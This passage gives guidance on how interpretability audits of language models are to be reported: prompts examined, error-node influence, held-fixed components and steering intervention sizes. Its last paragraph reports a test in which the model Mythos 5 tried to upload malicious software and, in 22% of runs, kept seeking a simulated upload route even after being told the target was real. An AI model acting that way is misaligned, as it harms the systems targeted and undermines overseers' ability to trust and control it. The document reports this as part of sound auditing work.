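An auditor should report which prompts they examined, how they chose them, and on how many the analysis failed. A mechanism found on one prompt may not be the one the model uses on another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The auditor should also name the exact version of the model, because Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

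Readers need to know what share of the influence starts at error nodes in every graph that supports a conclusion. An average over many graphs isn't enough, because the transcoder may perform worst on the prompt that matters most.

An audit report should list the parts of the model that the auditor held fixed when building the graph and when testing it. If the auditor fixed the same parts both times, the tests can't show what the graph missed in those parts, so at least one test should let the whole model respond.

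The audit report should also state the size of each intervention, the controls, and any other features changed at the same time. For the steering experiments on Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a strength of 0.1 times the average activation norm in the model's middle layer, which was roughly the highest strength that didn't make the outputs degenerate.

If a small change has no effect, that is only weak evidence that a larger one won't either. Clearer hints that the systems were real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, but when Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload its malicious software by the original route. In 22% of those runs, it still looked for a simulated way to upload the software, a detail that a report of only the main result would have omitted.
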